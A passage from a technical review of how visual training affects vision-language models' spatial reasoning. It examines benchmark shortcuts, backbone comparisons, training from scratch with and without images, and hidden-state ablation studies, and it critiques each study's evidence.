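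On the debiased questions, the trained model scored 16.7 points higher with the video than without it. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 points, so the increase depended on which questions the filters removed. Debiasing changed the difference by at most 2.2 points for five models without this training, perhaps because they had learned fewer of the shortcuts.

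The debiased version still contains shortcuts, since training raised the blind score on it by 11.7 points. It also has a different mix of questions, because the filters removed 54% of all questions, including 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones. A model's scores on the two versions are therefore hard to compare directly.

*Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports two models that scored 62.7% and 63.3% on VSI-Bench and 6.3 points less on the debiased version, and treats the small drop as a sign of real spatial understanding. But the model that Brown and colleagues trained dropped only 8.4 points with video, even though it had learned a lot that it could use without seeing the video. A blind score for the new models would be more informative. *SpatialDuet* (2026) compares two systems on the same debiased questions, which avoids the problem of the changed mix.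 Its lead over a baseline was 6.9 points on the full test split and about the same on the debiased questions.

*ReVSI* goes beyond filtering by correcting the object labels and measurements in 381 scenes, writing new questions and balancing the answers. On the seven question types that the two benchmarks share, VST-7B, a model trained for spatial tasks, beat its base model by 25.4 points on VSI-Bench and by 13.8 on *ReVSI*. SpaceR-7B scored 5.5 points above its base model on VSI-Bench but 3.4 points below it on *ReVSI*. Shortcuts may not explain all of these differences, because models trained on the old kind of data could also have learned its measurement errors. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) has since adopted *ReVSI* as its main benchmark and also reports VSI-Bench results.

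### Adding average sizes to the prompt

Yeh, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 3D VQAs*, tested how far a few averages could raise VSI-Bench scores. They calculated the average room size and the average size of each type of object from the benchmark's own answers, then added these figures to the prompts of two LLaVA-NeXT-Video models, which still saw the video. VLM-3R, which had been trained on spatial questions, did not get the averages. Scores are in per cent.

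| Question | 7B | 7B with averages | 72B | 72B with averages | VLM-3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 47 | 64 | 57 | 65 | 69 |
| Room size | 24 | 38 | 36 | 46 | 67 |
| Distance between objects | 14 | 61 | 23 | 57 | 49 |

The gains on size make sense if many objects are close to average. The gain on distance is larger and harder to explain, because you can't work out how far a sofa is from the door from the average length of a sofa. The averages may mainly have given the models a sense of scale. The average room in the benchmark is 20.5 square metres, or about 4.5 metres along each side if it is square, which rules out most wild guesses. Both models began well below the 32% they would have scored by always giving the most frequent answer, so any correction of scale could have helped them a lot.

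Yeh and colleagues conclude that a model can solve a significant part of the benchmark using dataset statistics. Their experiment supports this for size questions, but less clearly for distance questions. A model can also legitimately use known sizes to judge distance from a picture, and because the experiment has no condition without the video, it can't distinguish that use from guessing.

### ScanReQA: text, images and point clouds

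A point cloud is a set of points measured on the surfaces in a scene, each with 3D coordinates, so it gives a model depth directly, while a photograph gives only clues to it. *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents *ScanReQA*, a benchmark in which models answer questions about the same scanned rooms from text, images or point clouds. The text lists each object's type, location, size and appearance, and the images are 64 frames from the original video.

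The benchmark also addresses a shortcut: if lamps are nearly always on tables in the training data, a model can answer "on the table" without using the image. Zhang, Peng and colleagues therefore ask about every relation in both directions. If a chair is to the left of a desk, the model must say what is left of the desk, where the chair is relative to the desk, what is right of the chair, and where the desk is relative to the chair. It gets credit only if all four answers are right.

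Most models managed this on only a small share of the 1,104 relations. Text-only models averaged 3.5%, VLMs with images 5.5%, models with point clouds 6.3%, and two VLMs with extra training on 3D scenes 11.3%. (The paper's results table puts the text-only models last, although one sentence in the paper says they did best.) The groups differ in their models as well as their inputs. Some point-cloud models, for example, use much older language backbones.

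Two models took the test with both text and images. GPT-5.4 scored 4.0% with text and 7.3% with images, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.6% and 9.2%. These differences are too large to be chance, even though the text gave object positions as coordinates, which are more exact than anything in the images. One likely reason is that a list of coordinates doesn't show which side people would naturally view a desk from, while the video frames give some indication. Even so, all the scores were below 10%, so neither form of input helped these models much with this task.

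### The conditions for a gain

A picture can add information only if the text omits something, as captions do, or may be wrong, as the street maps were. The picture also has to show the missing fact, and video benchmarks don't always ensure this. VLMs often receive 16 to 64 frames of a video, while VSI-Bench's answers refer to the whole video. *ReVSI* found that sampling frames makes some questions unanswerable, especially with fewer than 32 frames, because the object in question never appears in the sampled frames. The model then has to guess, so the video appears not to help, even if the model would have recognised the object had it been shown.

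The model must also base its answer on the images. *ReVSI* tested this by removing every frame that showed a certain object and asking how many of that object there were. People always answered zero. GPT-5.2 did so 74.0% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 14.7%, while none of the six models with special spatial training exceeded 8.1%. VSI-Bench never asks about absent objects, so training on questions in its style did little to teach models that zero was a possible answer.

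A second test, with completely black videos, shows how much the measured value of a picture depends on whether the model guesses. On questions about object size, InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.0% with the real video and 50.3% with a black one, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.3% and 0.7%. The measured gain from the video was therefore 14.7 points for InternVL3.5 and 64.6 for Qwen3-VL, although they did almost equally well with it. Qwen3-VL could very probably estimate the length of a bed without seeing it, but the prompt told the models to answer from visual evidence, and a black video contains none. To measure how much a picture adds to a model's existing knowledge, researchers have to request a best guess in the blind condition.

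## Text-only spatial tests of models trained with and without images

The comparisons so far concern what a picture adds when a model answers a question. Training on pictures could also change the language backbone so that it reasons better about space even without a picture.

SpatialEval provided early evidence of such an effect. Wang and colleagues gave VLMs the written maps, mazes and grids without pictures and compared them with their text-only backbones. Most of the VLMs that could work without a picture did better than their backbones, with CogVLM as the exception. These are the grid scores for three of the pairs, in per cent:

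| Backbone | Backbone's score | Score of the LLaVA-1.6 model built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.1 | 73.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46 | 58.1 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B | 58 | 59.1 |

A fourth model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, was about level with its backbone at roughly 41%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training improves the backbone's spatial reasoning, but a 12-point gain after further tuning could come from following instructions better. The grid questions only require counting entries in a list or looking one up, and visual instruction tuning also gives a model practice in answering short questions in the expected form. A longer prompt alone raised Vicuna-13B's grid score by 21 points.

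### SiT-Bench: scenes turned into text

*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, SiT-Bench ("Spatial-in-Text"). It has 3,892 written questions in 17 subtasks, which include following routes, taking another viewpoint, rotating objects mentally and counting objects spread over several views. Most describe 3D scenes from photographs, video games and robot simulations, but some are about flat floor plans.

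The researchers took some questions from existing visual benchmarks, such as MindCube and Ego3D-Bench, replacing the pictures with machine-written descriptions and leaving out questions that depend on absolute sizes or distances. For the rest, they started with pictures that had no questions and used VLMs to write both the descriptions and the questions.

For questions about several views of one scene, the captioning prompt requires the VLM to describe each picture from left to right, name the objects at both edges, and note whether the frame cuts them off, so that a reader can tell where one view continues into the next. The VLM also sees the question, with an instruction not to answer it, so its captions are less likely than those in the MindCube experiment to leave out the object needed for the answer.

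DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then checked each item. It rejected an item if the captions didn't mention an object in the question, stated the answer outright, or allowed more than one answer. People reviewed the remaining items.

One item describes a black waist bag photographed from four sides. The captions place these things beyond the bag:

- front view: a large window
- left view: display shelves
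- back view: a desk with a plush toy on it
- right view: a black sofa

The question is what lies behind someone standing at the front-view camera's position and facing the same way. The back-view camera faces the opposite direction, so the desk beyond the bag in its view is behind the front-view camera, and the answer is the plush toy. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B inferred that the window was behind the viewer because it was behind the bag.

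People averaged 74.42% on the benchmark. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.46%, and guessing gives 27.30%. The 15-point gap is hard to interpret because the human participants were instructed to study the images and rely on their visual perception. If they saw images, they took a different test from the models.

The filtering also missed some flaws. One question asks whether a maroon car gets closer to a white one if it moves five metres north, and one of the captions says it would. Gemini 3 Pro cited that caption in its answer. On the 100 floor-plan questions about routes, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 95%, the same as people, although it averaged 30.53% on the whole benchmark. The position or wording of the correct option probably reveals many of those answers.

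### The matched pairs

Guo and colleagues tested several VLMs and the text-only models they were built on. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the same written questions. "Direct" means the model answered without a long chain of reasoning, and "thinking" means it wrote one first.

| Backbone | VLM | Backbone, direct | VLM, direct | Backbone, thinking | VLM, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
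| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.81 | 35.54 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.43 | 34.70 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 42.57 | 45.45 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.68 | 38.67 | 42.26 | 43.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | 34.68 | 39.95 | 42.26 | 38.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.91 | 42.10 | 45.04 | 45.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 37.91 | 43.27 | 45.04 | 46.43 |

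Guo and colleagues write that VLMs "consistently" beat their backbones, and suggest that visual training builds spatial knowledge into the language model's weights. The direct scores of the four VLMs built on Qwen3 fit this claim, with gains of 4.0 to 5.4 points. Results for the older Qwen2.5 pairs are less clear, since the 72B model gained 2.9 points and the 3B model gained 0.7, but the 7B model lost 1.7. With 3,892 questions, random variation would typically shift the difference between two models by about 1.1 points, so the 3B and 7B results could be due to chance.

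More than half of Qwen3-VL-8B's advantage over its backbone came from two subtasks that make up 13% of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.5% on counting objects across several views, and its backbone scored 26.6%. On object permanence, which tests whether a model can keep track of what exists across views, they scored 45.0% and 26.5%, respectively.

The counting gain is weak evidence of better spatial reasoning because less capable models also do well on that subtask. Qwen2.5-3B scored 42.5%, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored only 17.9%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 39.5%, was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. A model's tendency to answer with certain numbers may affect these scores more than its ability to combine views. On mental rotation, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both scored 24%, which is no better than guessing.

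### Thinking removes most of the advantage

When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, its score rose by 7.1 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B's rose by 3.6. This cut the VLM's advantage from 4.2 points to 0.6, too small to distinguish from chance. The advantage also shrank in the other pairs. Averaged over the four VLMs built on Qwen3, it was 4.7 points when the models answered directly and almost exactly zero when they reasoned first.

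One interpretation is that the text-only model already had most of the spatial knowledge it needed, but could use it only by working through the problem. The waist-bag question requires knowing that the front and back cameras face each other. Visual training may let a model use this fact immediately, while a text-only model has to derive it step by step. If visual training had supplied knowledge that the backbone lacked, longer reasoning would be less likely to close the gap.

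However, some of the VLM's advantage in direct answers could come from specialised training. Qwen3-8B is one model with a thinking mode that can be on or off, while the two Qwen3-VL-8B scores come from separate models, one trained to answer directly and one to reason. SiT-Bench includes a partial check with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later text-only release also trained to answer directly. It scored 36.59%, against 34.68% for Qwen3-4B and 38.67% for Qwen3-VL-4B, so a text-only update closed about half of the gap at that size.

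The thinking scores could also understate the VLM's ability. Qwen3-VL-8B took an average of 88 seconds per question and Qwen3-8B took 17, and both were limited to 8,192 reasoning tokens. If the VLM reached that limit more often, raising it might restore some of the VLM's lead.

### What else differs between a VLM and its backbone

As in any matched backbone comparison, the VLM's later training included more than images. The extra text and reinforcement learning could have improved Qwen3-VL's general reasoning, and so raised its scores on written spatial problems.

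VLMs wrote the descriptions in SiT-Bench, and Guo and colleagues cite the Qwen VLMs as the models that wrote the descriptions and questions for the new items. A VLM trained on millions of captions may find this style of text easier to read than its backbone does, and a Qwen VLM may find it easiest of all. The VLM's higher score could then reflect familiarity with captions more than an understanding of space. A fairer test would use descriptions written by people, or generated by a program from coordinates, as in *Theory of Space*.

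Neither change would separate the effect of images from that of extra training, which requires training the models under controlled conditions.

### Training from scratch with and without images

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models of six sizes with and without images. Every model trained on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. Some also received 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of multimodal data, made up of captioned pictures and web documents that mix pictures and text. A single layer converts patches of 32 by 32 pixels into vectors, which the language model processes without a separate vision encoder.

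The models range from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters per token. After training, they answered SpatialEval's map and maze questions as text only, with one solved example in the prompt. The researchers took the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Formatting errors therefore couldn't lower a model's score, which removes one of the doubts about the original SpatialEval comparison.

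The table shows average accuracy on the two tasks, in per cent, by amount of multimodal data. Guessing gives about 29%.

| Model size | None | 25 billion tokens | 50 billion | 75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.24 | 28.35 | 27.76 | 27.94 |
| 128 million | 27.89 | 26.80 | 25.05 | 30.17 |
| 340 million | 26.40 | 35.35 | 30.18 | 32.39 |
| 590 million | 29.87 | 32.93 | 36.06 | 38.93 |
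| 874 million | 32.65 | 34.96 | 37.95 | 33.07 |
| 3 billion | 35.95 | 39.28 | 38.04 | 41.43 |

The two smallest models scored close to chance, regardless of their training data. At the four larger sizes, every model trained with multimodal data beat the text-only model of the same size, by 4.7 points on average. The largest model gained 5.5 points from the full 75 billion tokens.

Wu, Wu and colleagues also write that the advantage grows with model size, but the final scores don't show a steady increase. With 75 billion multimodal tokens, the 590-million-parameter model gained 9.1 points and the 874-million-parameter model only 0.4. The gain didn't reliably grow with more multimodal data either.

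Scores also moved by several points during training. The 3-billion text-only model reached 40.28% after 225 billion tokens and then fell to 35.95% at the end, so the final comparison caught it at a low point. Averaging each model's last three checkpoints gives a more stable picture:

| Multimodal tokens | Average of the last three checkpoints, 3-billion model |
|---|---|
| None | 38.1 |
| 25 billion | 39.2 |
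| 50 billion | 36.3 |
| 75 billion | 42.2 |

On this measure, the model with the most multimodal data still scores 4.2 points higher than the text-only model, but the one with 50 billion tokens scores slightly lower. The evidence for a gain therefore depends more on the pattern across sizes than on any one pair of models.

Adding multimodal data barely changed general ability with text. On 16 text benchmarks, including the spatial one, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 44.77% without multimodal data and 46.03% with 75 billion tokens of it. The 874-million-parameter model's average fell slightly, from 37.30% to 36.71%. A general improvement of about one point is too small to explain a spatial gain of four or five points.

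Scores on individual benchmarks varied more than the average, though. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 48.7% to 54.2% on MBPP+, a programming test, and fell from 45.0% to 40.8% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Training on images is unlikely to have taught it programming, so a change of about five points on one benchmark can have other causes. The spatial result is more convincing because it appears at four model sizes.

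### Images or their captions?

The models trained on multimodal data also saw more text. They learned only by predicting text, so the captions and web documents gave them extra words on top of the 250 billion tokens that all the models shared. Captions often state where things are, so a text-only model trained on the captions without the images might have improved as much.

*More Than Seeing* compares matched training runs with and without the visual content, using models from 71 million to 3 billion parameters. It tests them on 15 text-only spatial benchmarks that cover the locations of objects, their relations and their arrangement. The scores are weighted averages over six groups of tasks, in per cent.

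| Model and amount of training | With visual content | Without visual content |
|---|---|---|
| 71 million parameters, 325 billion tokens | 15.41 | 15.10 |
| 3 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 22.56 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion parameters, 325 billion tokens | 44.25 | 39.87 |

By the end of training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 4.4 points higher with the visual content than without it. This is the best evidence so far that the pictures themselves help a model reason about space in plain text. The gap was only 1.8 points early in training, and it grew even though individual scores fluctuated.

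Most of the ability still developed without images. The 3-billion-parameter model trained without images improved from 20.81% to 39.87% as training continued. This 19-point gain is more than four times what adding images contributed.

Detailed written descriptions might provide the missing 4.4 points without pictures. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because web captions are usually short and leave out most of a scene's layout. Training a copy of the model on detailed descriptions instead of pictures would test it. Accuracy scores also can't show what the pictures changed inside the model. Experiments that alter hidden states, such as those in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), examine this more directly.

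### Flat puzzles and three-dimensional scenes

Wu, Wu and colleagues found the gain on SpatialEval's maps and mazes, which are two-dimensional, so images could help with them in ways that have little to do with 3D space.

In the written version of the maze, the cell below a given cell comes one full row later in the text, so a model has to work out the columns from a sequence that runs row by row. An image also enters the model as a sequence of patches, and predicting its caption may require working out which patches lie above and below each other. Training on images could therefore teach a model to recover the layout of a grid from a sequence, and this skill might carry over to grids written in text.

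The published scores combine the maze and map questions, so they don't show whether the models improved on both. If only the maze scores rose, the likely reason is practice with grids. The map questions are written as sentences about compass directions, so if those scores rose too, the models must have learned something more general about direction.

Many of SiT-Bench's questions do require changes of viewpoint in a 3D scene, but its model pairs differ in much more than whether they were trained on images. Giving SiT-Bench to models trained from scratch with and without images would combine these questions with a better-controlled comparison. Models of 3 billion parameters might be too weak for this test, since even Qwen2.5-3B scored only 34.81%, about seven points above guessing.

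The 3-billion-parameter model trained on 75 billion multimodal tokens scored 34.33% on SpatialEval questions with images and 41.43% on the text-only questions. This suggests that these models can't easily use what they learn from images when answering questions that include images. The two sets may not contain exactly the same tasks, but the difference is in the same direction as the modality gap in much larger models.

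### What text alone supplies

Text-only models also learn a good deal about how the world looks, which helps to explain why the effect of pictures is small. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, compared text-only Qwen3 models with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained only on images. They took 1,024 pairs of captions and photographs from Wikipedia, gave the captions to the language models and the photographs to DINOv2, and tested whether the two kinds of model treat the same items as similar.

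For each item, the measure takes the k nearest neighbours among the language model's vectors and the k nearest among the encoder's, and finds the share that the two lists have in common. It then averages over all n items:

alignment = (1/n) · Σ (neighbours in both lists / k)

If k is 10 and the lists for one photograph share three items, that photograph contributes 0.3. Neither model needs to process the other's kind of input, because the comparison uses only the lists of neighbours.

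Asking the language model to imagine seeing what the caption describes, then letting it write 128 tokens, raised its alignment with the vision encoder. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene lowered that alignment and raised its alignment with an audio encoder. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried-rice dish, and no such instruction, the model wrote general facts about the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to imagine seeing it, the model described rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes.

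The effect depended on suitable descriptions. Alignment fell when the researchers removed sensory words from the model's writing or added random visual words to the captions. The cue to see didn't help when they took the vectors from the prompt, before the model had written anything. This resembles the thinking results on SiT-Bench, where text-only models also did better after writing at length.

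Wang, Isola and Cheung also tested whether the cue improves answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B captioned the pictures in the visual benchmark MME, and text-only Qwen3-14B answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions from the captions. Telling Qwen3-14B to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%. The gain is small and covers many kinds of question. Sharing neighbours with a vision encoder mainly shows that a model groups things that look alike. Two photographs of fried rice can be neighbours wherever the plates are, so the measure is weak evidence about layout.

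Other kinds of text may matter more for reasoning about what is in a picture. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) draws on more than 100 controlled experiments that varied the mix of text used to train language models before they learned to process images. The models' ability to reason about images came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing. Extra text training is therefore a serious rival explanation for the gains in the matched pairs, since a VLM may have trained on more of this material than its backbone did.

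### Studies that found no gain

Two studies that looked for a wider benefit from visual training found little or none. *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (2021) compared the quality of language representations in models trained on text and images with that in similar models trained on text alone. Training with images sometimes helped, but by too little to support a general benefit. Models at that time were often trained on images from narrow domains, so the result may not apply to training on the scale of Qwen3-VL.

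The more recent study, *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers 30 language models and uses more than 1,700 new questions about what people know through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. VLMs did no better than text-only models, whether the researchers compared word vectors or had the models answer questions. The models did much worse on vision than on the other senses and had trouble with questions about spatial perception and reasoning.

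This result counts against the idea that seeing many pictures gives a model a broad understanding of the physical world. It is weaker evidence against a small spatial gain. The models compared also differ in size and training, which can easily hide an effect of four or five points. Most of the questions are also about what things are like, such as how they look or feel, and images could help a model follow a route through a written maze without improving its answers to those questions.

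## Tracing visual training inside text-only reasoning

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Qi Zhang, Bohan Wang and colleagues looked for effects of image training inside VLMs. They deleted one component of the models' internal states while the models answered text-only questions. This usually hurt answers to spatial questions more than answers to logic questions. The models therefore seem to rely on the component, but the evidence that it comes from vision is much weaker.

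### Finding and removing a direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Chameleon-7B the list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each number a fixed weight, and the weighted sum is the hidden state's position along that direction. If hidden states for text lie further along some direction than those for images, we can use that position to distinguish text from images.

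Qi Zhang and colleagues used the direction from the average image state to the average text state:

v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

Each μ is an average, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. While the model answered a question, they changed its hidden states h as follows:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Here h·v is the component of h along v, and α is the fraction of that component to remove, so α = 1 removes all of it.

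Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the states averaged (5, 4) for text and (1, 1) for images. The difference between the averages is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives v = (0.8, 0.6). A hidden state of (3, 1) extends 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3 units along v. Subtracting 3 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.6, −0.8), which extends 0 units along v. The subtraction doesn't change the part of the hidden state at right angles to v.

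The reasoning behind such tests comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020). If a model uses a piece of information for a task, deleting that information should make the model worse at the task. The same work found that information can be readable from hidden states even when the model doesn't use it, so deletion is a better test of whether the model uses it.

### The models, the tasks and the controls

The study covers ten models from six families. Chameleon, Emu3 and Liquid turn images into tokens that share a vocabulary with words. Qwen3-VL uses a vision encoder, and BAGEL and Janus-Pro have separate routes for understanding and generating images. For Chameleon-7B, the researchers calculated the direction from its table of token vectors, without using any images. For most of the others, they averaged hidden states at text and image positions in about 50 mixed sequences.

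Most of the questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In the main spatial task, *navigate*, the model reads a series of steps and turns and decides whether they lead back to the start. The symbol-manipulation tasks include evaluating expressions such as "not (True and False)" and working out who is lying from a chain of statements. The measure of selective damage is the change in accuracy on the symbol task minus the change on the spatial task, so a positive gap means accuracy fell more on the spatial task.

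The researchers repeated the removal with random directions and at other layers. For Chameleon, they also scaled the random removals to take away as much of the hidden state as the original removal did. They applied some of the VLMs' directions to text-only models as well.

### The damage to each kind of task

The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Spatial task | Symbol task | Gap |
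|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | navigate, −27.6 | Boolean expressions, +5.6 | 33.2 |
| Emu3 | navigate, −41.6 | Boolean expressions, −20.8 | 20.8 |
| Liquid | navigate, −12.8 | Boolean expressions, +8.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | coloured objects, −28.7 | who is lying, +1.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | coloured objects, −82.0 | who is lying, +19.3 | 101.3 |

None of 101 random directions matched the effect in Chameleon-7B. In the test that equalised the amount removed, the real direction produced a gap of 15.2 points, while the random ones averaged −1.9. Removing the real direction at layer 5 caused the 27.6-point loss, but removing it at layer 20 changed accuracy by less than a point. General damage to the hidden state is therefore a poor explanation for the Chameleon result.

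The drops in *navigate* scores are harder to attribute to lost spatial ability. The questions are yes-or-no, so a model that loses track of the route can still get about half of them right by guessing. Chameleon-7B fell from 42.0% to 14.4% and Emu3 fell to zero, so both must have stopped giving usable answers or become systematically wrong. The researchers acknowledge that changes in how Chameleon answers partly explain its results on yes-or-no tasks.

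Perspective taking in Qwen3-VL-8B gives cleaner evidence. In this task, the model chooses which of four options describes how a layout would appear from another position. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easier set and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the harder one, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model still finished at least 94% of its answers, and using random directions instead changed accuracy by at most four points.

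Yet the same removal hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B on *navigate*, which people and language models had rated as the most spatial of the main tasks. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the *navigate* score rose by 39.3 points in one run and fell by 13.4 in another. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the procedure. Removing the direction from layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its score on coloured objects by 75.7 points, but removing it from layers 0 to 8 lowered the score by only 28.7. These results show that the direction matters, but they don't measure how much a model relies on it.

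### Whether visual training created the structure

Qi Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual training introduced a structure in Chameleon that the language model lacked, and amplified one in Qwen that the language model already had.

Their evidence for Chameleon is that its direction has almost no effect in the text-only LLaMA-7B, where *navigate* fell by only 2.0 points. But Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch on mixed text and images, so LLaMA-7B has a similar design but is not the model Chameleon was built from. Two separately trained models can store the same information along different directions. The researchers themselves say that transfers between unrelated families should fail by default and reveal little, and that objection applies here.

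BAGEL may be a better example of training introducing a new structure. *Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) describes both its understanding and generation parts as built on a Qwen language model. In the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, BAGEL's direction lowered the *navigate* score by 5.3 points but did not selectively damage spatial tasks. This is consistent with the structure arising during BAGEL's later training, although that training could also have moved an existing structure to a new direction.

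The transfers worked for Qwen. The direction from Qwen2.5-VL produced an 18.5-point gap in Qwen2.5-7B, a model documented as trained only on text. The direction from Qwen3-VL-8B produced a gap of about 34 points in its backbone, Qwen3-8B, compared with 30.0 in the VLM itself. So the structure existed before the visual training, and these figures don't show that it grew stronger. The removal also lowered the backbone's scores by about five points on every task, which didn't happen in the VLM, so visual training may have made the effect more selective.

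Other work also finds that text-trained models already have much of what visual training seems to add. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya et al., 2025) decoded object positions from the hidden states of language models and found evidence that the models use them. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese et al., 2025) compared seven VLMs with their backbones on questions about written scene descriptions. The questions replaced a word such as "dog" with a broader one such as "mammal". Six of the VLMs did better than their backbones, but in most pairs the two models were about equally good at judging facts such as whether a dog is a mammal. The VLMs were better at using knowledge that both models had, much as reasoning at length let text-only models catch up on SiT-Bench.

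### Models that also generate images

*G²TR* (2026) describes BAGEL as having separate visual encoders and separate groups of parameters for understanding and generating images, with both routes sharing attention over one sequence. This design let Qi Zhang and colleagues calculate one direction for each route. Removing the generation direction hurt spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than symbol tasks. Removing the understanding direction hurt spatial tasks by 10.9 points less than symbol tasks, a difference that could be chance. On a written path-finding task, performance fell by 12.4 points without the generation direction and by 0.4 points without the understanding direction. The researchers suggest that learning to draw compresses spatial information into a single direction, while learning to recognise things leaves it mixed with other information.

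The Janus-Pro results give this less support. The generation direction produced a gap of 8.0 points in the main test, but in a broader run the *navigate* score fell by 28.7 points without the generation direction and by 24.0 without the understanding direction, so both mattered about equally.

The damage in BAGEL was also not limited to spatial tasks. Removing the generation direction lowered its score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems by 53.6 points. One possible reason is that this direction accounts for 47% to 58% of the hidden state's squared length, most of which barely varies between inputs. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that a network may depend on such a near-constant component even if it carries no information about the input, so setting it to zero can make an uninformative direction look important. Replacing the component with its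 average value would avoid this problem, but the BAGEL experiments were designed to shrink it towards zero.

### Binding objects to properties

Training on images can also change binding, the way a model links an object to its properties. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) studied this with lists of coloured shapes. For example, a model might be told that there is a red circle and a green triangle, that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, and then be asked which item is red. It can answer by position, using the fact that the first shape is red, or by content, linking red to "circle" and "circle" to item A.

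A small model trained on written lists of up to eight shapes was perfect on lists of that length but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. After it was trained on pictures of the shapes, still with at most eight, and returned to text, its accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%.

To find out why, Buzeta and colleagues swapped hidden states between pairs of prompts designed so that relying on position and relying on content would give different answers. The text-only model relied almost entirely on position, and the image-trained model mainly on content. The researchers suggest that images discourage relying on position because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture.

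Pictures also make the input much longer, which could help with long lists. To check this, meaningless tokens were inserted into the written lists, and the text-only model reached 57.5%. According to the training details, the image-trained model started from this improved version, so it is fairer to compare its 69.5% with 57.5%. The standard errors are 3.3 and 6.8 points, respectively, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. The image-trained model also received extra text training.

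The Qwen models show a similar pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on a written retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B. The VLM also relied more on content relative to position, with a ratio of 2.46 against 1.82. But the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes extra training on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, which could also improve retrieval from long lists.

A shape's location never affected the answer, so if images did cause the change, they did it without teaching the model anything about space. But location can matter when a model processes an image. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that VLMs use spatial indices to track which features belong to which object.

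### What the removed direction carries

Binding, or keeping track of which property belongs to which object, may describe the Qwen results better than spatial imagery does. The coloured-objects task largely depends on matching colours to things. Qi Zhang and colleagues tested recall of colours and materials from descriptions with no spatial relations. Removing the direction lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score only from 100% to 96%, but lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's from 100% to 29%. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to track objects as someone repainted them, removing the direction lowered its score by 20.7 points after three changes and 52.0 after twelve. Removing random directions left the score at 100%. Perspective taking also needs binding, because the model has to remember which object is where. But the loss on that task was large even with nothing to update, which suggests that binding over many steps isn't the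 whole explanation.

The researchers use "vision-shaped" for structure that visual training introduced or strengthened, and they don't claim that the model forms an image. Even in this limited sense, the label is partly an assumption. A structure that already works in text-only Qwen2.5-7B didn't need visual training. For Qwen3-VL-8B, images of random pixels gave almost the same direction at layer 8 as photographs did (a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical). Random pixels show no objects or layout, so the direction mostly marks whether a token comes from text or an image. It also poorly predicts where the *navigate* route ends, although other parts of the hidden state contain that information.

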